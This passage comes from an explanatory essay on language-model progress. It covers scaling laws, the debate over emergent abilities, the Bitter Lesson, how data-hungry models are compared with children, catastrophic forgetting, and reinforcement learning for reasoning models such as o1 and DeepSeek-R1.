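| Loss from finite data, B/D^b | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss, L | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's limited data hurt its performance five times as much as its limited size did, so training a smaller model on more data was clearly worthwhile. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. A smaller model also takes less compute to fine-tune and run, as *EfficientLLM* (2025) points out.

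Researchers disagree about why the two laws differed. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the difference to the earlier study's use of models that had not finished training, which made large models trained on little data look better than they were. Pearce and Song (2024) instead attribute much of the gap to how Kaplan's team counted parameters, combined with the small size of the team's models. The Chinchilla fit also had faults. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, refitted the formula to data recovered from the original plots and obtained noticeably different constants, though these still favoured increasing size and data about equally.

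The formula minimises the loss for a given training budget, but developers may also want a model that is cheap to run. A company that expects millions of users may train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because the total saving from running a smaller model outweighs the extra cost of training.

The formula also shows how quickly the returns diminish. Halving the part of the loss due to finite model size takes about 8 times as many parameters, and halving the part due to finite data takes about 12 times as many tokens. Doing both takes over 90 times as much compute and a supply of new text that may not exist. The loss is an average over text like the training text, so a falling loss does not show how well a model will perform under a distribution shift, or which tasks it will be able to do.

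### Sudden abilities, or sudden scores

Some abilities seemed to appear abruptly even though the loss fell smoothly. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the full model got 80%. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They said that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict such abilities, and that further scaling might produce more of them.

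Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, over 92% of the reported cases involved one of two strict scores. One gives credit only if every character of the answer is right, and the other only if the model chooses the right multiple-choice option. When the researchers scored GPT models' arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the models improved gradually with size. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more strictly.

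A steady improvement in accuracy per token can produce a much larger rise in the share of answers that are entirely correct. Suppose a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.80 to 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, the share of fully correct answers rises from 11% to 20%, 35% and 60%. For a 100-token answer, the share is below 1% when p is 0.95 and 37% when p is 0.99.

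The same calculation suggests that scoring explains only part of GPT-3's jump in addition. If a sum has three digits and the errors are independent, 10% of answers correct means about 46% of digits correct, and 80% of answers correct means about 93% of digits correct. Counting only fully correct answers made a twofold improvement look eightfold, but the twofold improvement was real and came from a single step up in model size. Scoring doesn't explain why accuracy per digit rose so much at that point. In practice, errors are also not independent, since a forgotten carry can make more than one digit wrong.

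*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reports that some jumps in ability also appear under smoother scores. When researchers train the same model from several random seeds, the copies can split into those that have a skill and those that lack it, with none in between. The average score then rises gradually with model size because a growing share of the copies has the skill.

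The two sides partly answer different questions. The strict score matters to someone who needs a correct sum or a program that runs, and Wei and colleagues were right that it can rise very quickly. Someone forecasting progress should look for a smoother underlying measure, as Schaeffer and colleagues recommend, and a burst on one measure may be steady improvement on another. But pretraining loss is too general for this purpose, and a forecaster has to know which ability to measure before any model has it.

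### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), published a year before GPT-3, gave a general reason to expect scaling to succeed. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge.

He gave four examples. The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program in a human understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

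Sutton attributed the pattern to the falling cost of computation. During a single research project the available computing power hardly changes, so building in knowledge is the obvious way to get better results, and it works for a while. Over a slightly longer period computation becomes far cheaper, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way of methods that could use the extra computation. He thought only search and learning could make use of unlimited computation.

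If he is right, most of the weaknesses the critics describe will go away as the methods develop. Marcus had wanted researchers to build in explicit rules, but GPT-3 learned to add without being given the rules of arithmetic. In vision, larger and more varied datasets made CLIP more robust and weakened the preference for texture, also without any special mechanism.

Sutton's historical argument is weakened by his choosing examples after the outcome was known and leaving out general methods that used a lot of computation and led nowhere. Human design also mattered more than his summary implies. Hernandez and Brown calculated that better network designs and training methods reduced the cost of matching AlexNet's performance by more than Moore's law would have. Sutton could reply that improvements such as residual connections are general and contain no knowledge of cats or cars.

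Brooks replied to the essay a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that people still supplied knowledge, but now did so through the design of the network and the collection and labelling of the data. Convolution, for example, builds in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. A network that had to learn this from data would need far more computation.

Evidence from 2020 supports both of them. Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google applied a Transformer to pictures, without convolution. Trained on ImageNet alone, it did worse than comparable residual networks, but after pretraining on 300 million pictures it did better. Built-in knowledge therefore helped when data were limited but wasn't needed when there were enough, roughly as Sutton claimed. But doing without it took hundreds of times more labelled pictures, which people or companies had to provide.

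Brooks had other objections that scale has not resolved. He thought something was missing from a method that needs millions of examples where a person may need a handful, even if the network eventually succeeds. He also thought that any judgment of a solution should count the electricity it uses and the human work of preparing it, and that training was becoming too expensive for universities. Chips were also improving more slowly. Sutton's explanation had rested on computation becoming cheaper, but much of the later growth in training compute came from companies buying more processors, and text does not become cheaper the way computation does.

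Sutton has doubts about treating the success of large language models as proof of the Bitter Lesson, as many people did. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that language models use massive computation but said they also take in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method built on human knowledge being overtaken. Patel asked why developers couldn't start from a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton answered that this was possible in principle, but that in every earlier case researchers had become too attached to the human knowledge they started with.

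He was as critical as Marcus about generalisation. He said that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems it is trained on, but if several solutions exist, nothing in the algorithm makes it find one that generalises well. When a network does generalise well, he credited the researchers who had tried different designs until one worked. The cows and camels example shows the same problem, which neither scaling law addresses.

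Sutton went further and said that we are not seeing transfer anywhere, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments on fine-tuning. Yosinski's networks did better on one half of ImageNet because they had first been trained on the other half, and ULMFiT needed a tenth of the labels because it had been pretrained on Wikipedia. Both results are compatible with his narrower claim that no standard algorithm is designed to find features that will transfer. Pretraining on broad data makes useful features likely because many different predictions depend on them, but it gives no guarantee for cases that the data do not cover.

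## From 2020: how much data the methods need, and why they forget

Pretraining reduced the number of labelled examples that a new task needs, but the model first had to train on an enormous amount of other text. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020. Qwen3, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, trained on 36 trillion, 120 times as many. Most leading American developers no longer publish how many tokens their models train on.

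### A child's words and a model's tokens

Children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, according to Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. Over three years that comes to between 3.6 million and 36 million words. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are roughly 27 trillion words. The ratios are

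27 trillion / 36 million = 750,000

27 trillion / 3.6 million = 7.5 million

Qwen3's training text also includes computer code and over a hundred languages. The conversion is less accurate for these, but that would not change the result much. Counting an older child's experience reduces the ratio. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) assumes that children acquire language from less than 100 million words, and estimates that language models need a thousand to ten thousand times as much. Qwen3 was trained on about 270,000 times as much text as the 100 million words assumed for a child.

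These ratios compare all of Qwen3's training data with what a child needs to start talking, so they don't show how much text a model would need to reach the child's level. A smaller experiment is more informative. Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, told *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, becomes "a nonsense generator" when trained on 30 million words (cited in Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*).

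Frank's own study, from the same month, examined how learning speeds up. He used parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say between the ages of 8 and 36 months, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

(age)^κ

If κ is 1, each month of experience counts as much as any other. A child who gets 10% older, going from 20 to 22 months, then has 10% higher odds of saying the word. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, the odds become about 2.7 times as high over the same two months. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

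Frank then trained small GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of recorded speech to and by children. The models' values of κ clustered around 1. Consistent with the scaling laws, each doubling of the data removed about 20% of the loss that more data could still remove, whether the model had seen half a million words or many million.

One weakness of the comparison is that it measures children's progress by age. Children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, so the estimate of κ includes those improvements as well as whatever children gain from the words they already know. The models were also tiny by present standards. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which looks more like a child's quick learning, but it had trained on thousands of times as much text.

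### The BabyLM contest

In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest since 2023, researchers train the best language model they can on a child-sized amount of text. One track allows 100 million words and another allows 10 million, which is about ten months of speech at Frank's highest rate. Since 2025 the rules have also limited most models to about ten passes through the text. The organisers added this limit because more passes raised the scores, which favoured teams with more computers, and because no child hears the same conversation hundreds of times.

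The contest shows that a model can learn a good deal of grammar from a small amount of data. In one test, BLiMP, a model has to give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a slightly altered, ungrammatical one. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some of the 2025 entries did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. On the GLUE tasks, which require more understanding, the entries still scored below both Llama and people.

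The organisers also considered giving the models their tasks in a prompt, as with GPT-3, to avoid fine-tuning. They abandoned the idea because the models could not learn from examples in a prompt. Earlier research had found that the internal mechanism for this develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, far beyond the token budget.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for 2026 in English, Dutch and Chinese. In the 10-million-word English track, the highest score on 8 September was 42.25, from a team at Zhejiang University that let an AI system design and run the experiments. That score averages nine measures that use different scales, so the separate results are more informative. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) list them in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* for their own two models and the eight best from other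 teams. The ten models scored between 67 and 73 on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50, and between 36 and 41 on a test of everyday physical common sense, where guessing gives 37.5.

In the multilingual track, the leading entry at the time of submission scored 52.4, against 45.9 for the organisers' baseline. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) used an existing language model to shorten the English text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. That model had been trained on trillions of tokens, so some of what it had learned probably reached the small model through the rewritten text. On the public tests, joining short texts into passages of 512 words added about 6 points, while shortening and translating them added less than 3.

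Progress in the contest has not been steady. In the 100-million-word track of 2025, the best entry scored 58.4 on the language tests, while a baseline built from the previous year's winning method scored 63.0. Better methods have enabled models to learn more from small amounts of training data, but they are nowhere near closing a gap of several hundred thousand times.

### Is the comparison fair?

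One reply is that a newborn doesn't start from random parameters. MIT cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum holds that humans are "intelligent from the start", according to MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*. If evolution produced that early intelligence, it served partly as pretraining, and a fair count of the data humans need would include their ancestors' experience.

The size of the genome limits this argument. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. A language model with 100 billion parameters takes up some 200 gigabytes. Evolution can't have stored a vocabulary, and no ancestor heard modern English. It could have supplied a brain well organised for learning, and perhaps some expectations about objects and people. That is more like choosing a network's design and learning rule than pretraining it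 on text. On this view, evolution explains how children learn language from so few words, but the methods still lack whatever it supplied.

Another reply is that words are a small part of what a child takes in. Neuroscience News' *Why Children Learn Language Faster Than AI* describes children learning by looking, touching, moving and dealing with other people. LeCun has estimated that about 10¹⁴ bytes reach a child's brain through the eyes in the first four years, roughly as much as the largest text datasets contain. The figure is a rough upper limit on useful information, because one moment of vision is much like the next. Children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so sight can't be the whole explanation.

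Training small models on images as well as text has so far helped little. No entry beat the baselines in BabyLM's image-and-text track in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 scored well below them. The organisers suspect that the image data they supply holds the models back, so these results are better evidence about current methods than about the value of images. *Baby Scale* (2026), which trained models on the speech that individual children heard, found that the composition and coverage of the speech mattered as well as its quantity.

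The most convincing reply is that a large part of Qwen3's 27 trillion words supplied knowledge that a three-year-old doesn't have, such as how to explain a contract, correct a computer program or translate Finnish. No adult could learn all of that from 100 million words, so the ratio of 750,000 is a poor measure of inefficiency. But this reply doesn't explain the BabyLM results, where models trained on about as many words as a child hears lack abilities that children have.

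### When the text runs out

Sample efficiency would matter less if developers could always collect more text. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the public text written by people amounts to about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure already excludes low-quality text and allows for repeated use. They expected developers to use up the whole supply between 2026 and 2032.

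Qwen3 used about an eighth of the estimated supply of 300 trillion tokens. If the largest training sets grew from there by two and a half times a year, they would reach that limit in a little over two years, in 2027. But the estimate leaves out text written by models and private text such as emails. Progress could also continue past the limit, because developers can keep adding computation.

The simplest way to go on is to use the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with different amounts of repetition. They fitted a formula for how much new text a repeated dataset is worth. If the dataset has U tokens and the model passes through it k times, the equivalent amount of new text is

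U + 15.4 U (1 − e^(−(k − 1)/15.4))

| Passes through the dataset | Equivalent in new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × U |
| 4 | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 10.6 × U |
| 40 | 15.2 × U |
| No limit | 16.4 × U |

Training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text. Going from 16 passes to 40 adds 24 passes but helps less than five passes over new text would, and repetition beyond that is nearly useless.

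Those numbers depend on the training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford studied how best to train a model with 200 million tokens and no limit on computation. With the usual settings, larger models and more passes over the text eventually made the loss worse, because the models memorised the text. Weight decay discourages memorising by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. When the researchers made it about 30 times stronger than usual, the loss kept falling as the models grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the loss further.

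They extrapolate that all these changes together would match the standard method with about a fifth of the data. A user would not have to run the whole group of models, because a single model an eighth of the size, trained to imitate the group, kept 83% of the benefit of combining them. A fivefold saving would matter a great deal to a company that is running out of text, but it is small compared with the difference between how much data a model needs and how much a child needs.

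Changing the training task also makes repeated passes over the same text more useful. A model trained only to predict the next word has the same predictions to make on every pass. BERT is trained to fill in hidden words, so it has new predictions to make whenever different words are hidden. Diffusion language models also vary how much of the text is hidden, from a few words to nearly all of them. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that diffusion models overtook next-word predictors when text was scarce and computation plentiful, because they kept improving over many more passes.

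BabyLM also tests this situation. As *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, its rules limit the text and the number of passes but not the arithmetic done on each pass. Here the benefit of computation is less clear. A diffusion model had the best language score among the 2025 entries in the 100-million-word track, though it did not beat every baseline. But Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between the computation an entry used and its score in either English track. Extra computation helps only if it is used in a way that prevents memorising.

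### Practice sequences from another model

Researchers at Tel Aviv University and Stanford have tried to do part of the training without human text. Buș (2026), in *Inteligența artificială își schimbă regulile de învățare*, describes their method, which Tel Aviv University presented in November 2026. One model generates sequences of symbols, and a second learns to predict the next symbol. The first model gradually changes its sequences to make the second better at prediction.

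The researchers tested the trained model on language, images, sound, music, computer code and DNA. Its predictions improved as they used more computation to train it, though none of the training data was real.

For example, suppose a sequence begins 7, 2, 9, 7, 2. A good guess for the next symbol is 9, because the earlier pattern seems to be repeating, and the same reasoning would work for musical notes, letters or DNA bases. A model already trained to find many kinds of pattern could have less to learn when it is trained on real text.

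The researchers say the main limit is that a model trained only on generated sequences learns no facts about the world, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water. AlphaZero also learned without human data, but the rules of Go fully described its world. The researchers therefore suggest the method as preparation, after which a model might learn more efficiently from real data. If that works at a large scale, a model would need less text to learn how to predict, but no less to acquire knowledge.

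### How a new task overwrites an old one

People keep learning after school, but a deployed language model's parameters normally stay fixed until its developer trains it again, even if a user corrects a mistake. *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, an Indian Express article covering a March 2026 paper by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, describes how engineers today collect new data and rebuild the model when conditions change.

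Developers can't simply keep training on whatever arrives, because of catastrophic forgetting, the problem that McCloskey and Cohen found in 1989. A model with two parameters is enough to show how it happens:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, which gives the right answer. In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 3. The model predicts 1, so the updates raise w₁ until it reaches 3. They do not change w₂, because its input is 0 and so it does not affect the error on task B. The model now solves task B, but its answer on task A has gone from 2 to 4.

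The model could get both tasks right with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1. Training on a mixture of A and B would find these values, but training on B alone doesn't, because the loss for task B doesn't include errors on task A.

Large networks share parameters between tasks in the same way. The brain seems to avoid the problem partly by dividing the work between two regions. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly.

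The standard remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples into the new training data. This works, but developers have to keep the old data and pay to train on it again, and the cost grows with the amount the model has to remember.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can have trouble with a series of tasks even when it doesn't need to remember the earlier ones. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta tested this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They gave a network a long series of tasks, and in each one it had to learn to tell two ImageNet categories apart using 1,200 small training pictures. They scored it only on the current task, so forgetting earlier tasks did not lower its score.

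On early tasks the network got up to 89% of new pictures right. By the 2,000th task it got 77%, about the same as a linear classifier, which has no middle layers. The tasks were no harder, but the network had become less able to learn from them, which researchers call loss of plasticity.

Another experiment trained a residual network on CIFAR-100, adding five categories at a time and keeping the images from earlier categories. At first the earlier training helped, but by the time the network had all 100 categories, it was about 5 percentage points less accurate than a new network trained on all of them from the start.

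One cause is that rectified units can stop learning. If training makes a unit's total input negative for every picture, the unit always outputs zero. Its slope is then zero too, so gradient descent no longer changes it. Over thousands of tasks, more and more units can end up this way. The parameters also tend to grow, so a step of the usual size changes them proportionally less.

As a remedy, Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which resets a very small share of the least useful units to new random values during training. This kept accuracy from declining over thousands of tasks. BBF, the Atari program, deals with the same problem more crudely by resetting part of its network. The networks Dohare and colleagues tested were small, though, and had to learn far more separate tasks than a language model normally does after pretraining. Their results give reason to expect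 the same problem in a model that never stops training, but don't show how soon it would appear in a very large one.

### Fine-tuning that forgets less

How much a model forgets depends on the kind of training as well as the amount. *RL's Razor* (2025), by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal of MIT, compared two ways of teaching language models a new skill. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers from another source, while RL trains it on answers it wrote itself. When the two methods reached the same score on the new task, the model trained with RL had kept more of its old abilities.

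For example, suppose a problem has two correct solutions, and the model already gives one 20% of the time and the other 0.1%. RL will mostly find and strengthen the familiar solution, whose probability has to rise only fivefold. If the examples for supervised fine-tuning use the unfamiliar one, its probability has to rise a thousandfold, which takes much larger changes to parameters that other tasks also need.

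The researchers found that how much a model forgot depended closely on how far its output probabilities had moved on the new task, whichever training method was used. In a small test case, they constructed supervised examples that kept this movement as small as possible, and a model trained on them forgot even less than one trained with RL. Models trained with RL therefore forget less because they stay closer to the original model.

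In January 2026 Shenfeld and other colleagues used this finding in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. Their method needs expert examples but no reward. A copy of the model, with an expert's solution in its prompt, acts as the teacher. The model itself doesn't get the solution, and learns to match the teacher's probabilities on answers the model generated. It forgot much less than with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and did better on the new tasks. It also learned several skills in a row without getting worse at the earlier ones. This is among the most promising results of the year, but learning a few skills is much less than learning continuously for years.

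Yang and colleagues tried a related idea on their BabyLM entry. They trained the model further on passages with more of the nearby clues hidden, and penalised it for changing its predictions on ordinary passages. Both versions trained this way beat versions that were simply trained for longer from the same starting point, but the overall score rose only from 42.02 to 42.25.

Their controlled experiments also showed a problem with how researchers measure forgetting. After further training, a model could regain its score on familiar items but still fail to apply what it had learned to new ones. A test that repeats the old questions can therefore miss part of what the model has lost.

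The publication Transformer reports that Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever regard the lack of continual learning as a major obstacle, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the problem may be easier than it looks. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026. The methods published that year reduce forgetting during planned rounds of training, but none has yet been shown to let a widely used model learn safely from each day's conversations.

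## 2024 to 2026: reinforcement learning applied to language models

Before 2024, developers used RL on language models mainly to make chatbots more helpful. People compared pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learned to predict which answer people would prefer, and RL trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. In 2024 the emphasis moved to problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Rewards based on these automatic checks are called verifiable rewards. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned through RL to write out long intermediate steps before it answers.

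### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) includes results on AIME, an exam for the strongest mathematics students in American high schools. On the 2024 problems, o1 got 74% right in one attempt, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, got 12%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised o1's score to 83%.

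OpenAI said RL had taught o1 to improve its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. The model learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one failed. Accuracy rose smoothly as OpenAI used more computation for RL and as it let the model think for longer. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or how it calculated rewards. The improvement was uneven, since people did not prefer the preview of o1 to GPT-4o on some ordinary writing tasks.

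### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and explained how it was trained. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, without first fine-tuning it on human solutions. That pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

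For each question, the model writes 16 answers. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if its final result matches the known one or its code passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. The model also earns a reward for separating its reasoning from its final answer. The reward does not depend on which steps the model takes.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer with the others to the same question:

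Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so

advantage of a right answer = (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

advantage of a wrong answer = (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The update makes tokens in right answers more probable and tokens in wrong answers less probable, in proportion to the advantage. AlphaGo's self-play training used the same rule, but with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss instead of the advantage. GRPO also limits how much one batch can change the model, and penalises the model for moving far from a recent copy of itself.

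The rarer a correct answer is, the larger its advantage. If only one answer in eight is right, its advantage is +2.65. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so when a correct answer begins with a mistake, training reinforces the mistake too. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward from a partial answer, which is meant to distribute the credit better. Guo and colleagues avoided this because the second network is usually about as large as the model itself, and because a long answer may later contradict its beginning, which makes the reward hard to predict partway through.

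R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem, and reached 86.7% with a majority vote over multiple attempts. On the hardest problems in MATH, another collection, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%.

Its answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek had not rewarded length or self-correction, so these habits presumably spread because answers that had them were right more often. Some of the change was less spontaneous, however. The word "wait" became much more frequent after step 8,000 of 10,400, and at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, at which point length and accuracy both jumped.

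R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable solutions and then applied RL. It then fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples and finished with RL that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, about the same as the full version of o1. DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller models on the 800,000 examples, a method called distillation, in which small models learn to imitate a larger one.

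### New abilities or old ones

Guo and colleagues thought much of R1-Zero's ability was already present in the base model. The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the model could already write plausible solutions, and RL could pick out the good ones. Other researchers asked whether RL did anything more than that.

The usual way to test this is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

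chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in 256 attempts about 99% of the time. If it were tested on a single attempt, it would look almost incapable of solving the problem. OpenAI saw a similar effect when it ran a version of o1 on the problems from the 2024 programming olympiad. The model scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem and 362 with 10,000, which was enough for a gold medal.

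*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by RL on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The RL versions did better when each model had one or a few attempts at a problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

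RL can raise a model's average score in one attempt while lowering the share of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. In 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. After RL it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average score in one attempt has risen from 6% to 45%, but the share of problems it can solve in 256 attempts has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

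GRPO can easily produce this result. With eight answers per question, all eight for B will be wrong about 85% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from B. Meanwhile, training on A changes parameters that B also depends on. In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

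Yue and colleagues read the base models' solutions to the hardest problems to check whether the models had guessed the answers. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 problems on which it was right less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them at least one solution had valid reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests.

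They concluded that current RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write, but doesn't give it new ones. Distillation widened the range of problems a model could solve, because a larger model supplied solutions the smaller one would not have found. But they tested only models with up to 32 billion parameters, and left open whether much more RL would change the result.

### Training for longer

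Researchers at Nvidia replied in 2025 with ProRL, a method for training a small model by RL for much longer and on more varied tasks. They reported that the trained model could solve some problems the starting model never solved. Several of them then examined this claim with other researchers in *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). They gave each model up to 16,384 attempts per question and recorded which questions it solved at least once.

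| Questions, by which model solved them | Number |
|---|---|
| Both the starting model and ProRL | 2,388 |
| Only the starting model | 175 |
| Only ProRL | 48 |
| Neither | 793 |

These figures are for the second version of the ProRL model. Whether a model finds a very rare solution depends on luck, but luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses. The 48 gains were mostly outside mathematics, and on a few kinds of puzzle the first version of ProRL stayed ahead however many attempts the researchers allowed. So RL can extend what a model can solve in practice, but in this comparison the model lost more questions than it gained. The other reasoning models the researchers tested also lost more than they gained, though the differences were small for the largest ones.

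Wu and colleagues also trained separate copies of one model on the same mathematics data, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with RL. Supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of problems the model could solve on all six tests, while RL reduced it on four. This seems to conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that RL makes a model forget less, but both results could come from RL's tendency to strengthen solutions the model already prefers. Staying close to the original model protects its main abilities, but rare solutions can still disappear.

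Whether an ability counts as new depends on the number of attempts allowed. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised the success rate of single attempts from 12% to 96%. With 2,048 attempts, however, both the starting model and the trained model reached 100%, so RL had added no new ability on this puzzle as measured by pass@2,048.

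The difference in reliability matters far more for longer tasks. If a job has 20 steps of this difficulty and all of them have to be right, a model that gets each step right 96% of the time finishes the job 44% of the time. A model that gets each step right 12% of the time would need more than a billion billion attempts on average, so in practice it can't do the job. RL could therefore make long tasks possible by making familiar steps reliable, even if it never taught the model a new kind of step.

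### Training at the edge of ability

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove one cause of the limit, the questions on which every answer is wrong. They first measured how many attempts a model needed to solve each training problem, then picked 10 that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it did not solve in 256. A stronger model wrote solutions to these problems, and they fine-tuned the weaker model on the solutions before applying RL. They did this three times, measuring the model's limits again each time.

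This training raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The experiment used five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three mathematics tests. Training can therefore move the limit with very few outside examples, but the examples came from a stronger model, so the result doesn't show that RL could have done this alone.

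Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, did without a stronger model and changed the supply of problems. A program can generate any number of arithmetic puzzles, for instance, and vary how many numbers each one contains and how large they are. Their method favours settings that produce problems the model sometimes solves. It scores each problem by

regret = (1 if any answer is right, otherwise 0) − (share of answers that are right)

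If the model answers a problem eight times and is right once, the problem scores 0.875. The problem scores 0 if all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right, because the model would learn nothing from it. The program keeps the settings with high scores and alters them slightly. It also tries random settings in case the model can now solve harder problems.

They also changed the advantage formula to divide by the average distance from the mean instead of the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a problem with one right answer in eight only two-thirds as much total weight as a problem with four. The new formula gives both the same weight, so the hardest useful problems count as much as easier ones.

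On a dice puzzle, the model scored 71.8, while the alternatives stopped improving at 33.3. This is good evidence that a fixed set of problems was limiting RL. It is weaker evidence that the model gained new abilities, because solving the same problems more reliably can also raise the average score.

The main dispute is partly settled for small models. Ordinary RL mostly makes existing solutions more reliable and loses some rare ones, but longer training and better-chosen problems can produce exceptions. The leading developers now use much more RL on much larger models, but they rarely release the base models, so outside researchers usually can't repeat the comparison at that scale.

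### How much one reward can teach

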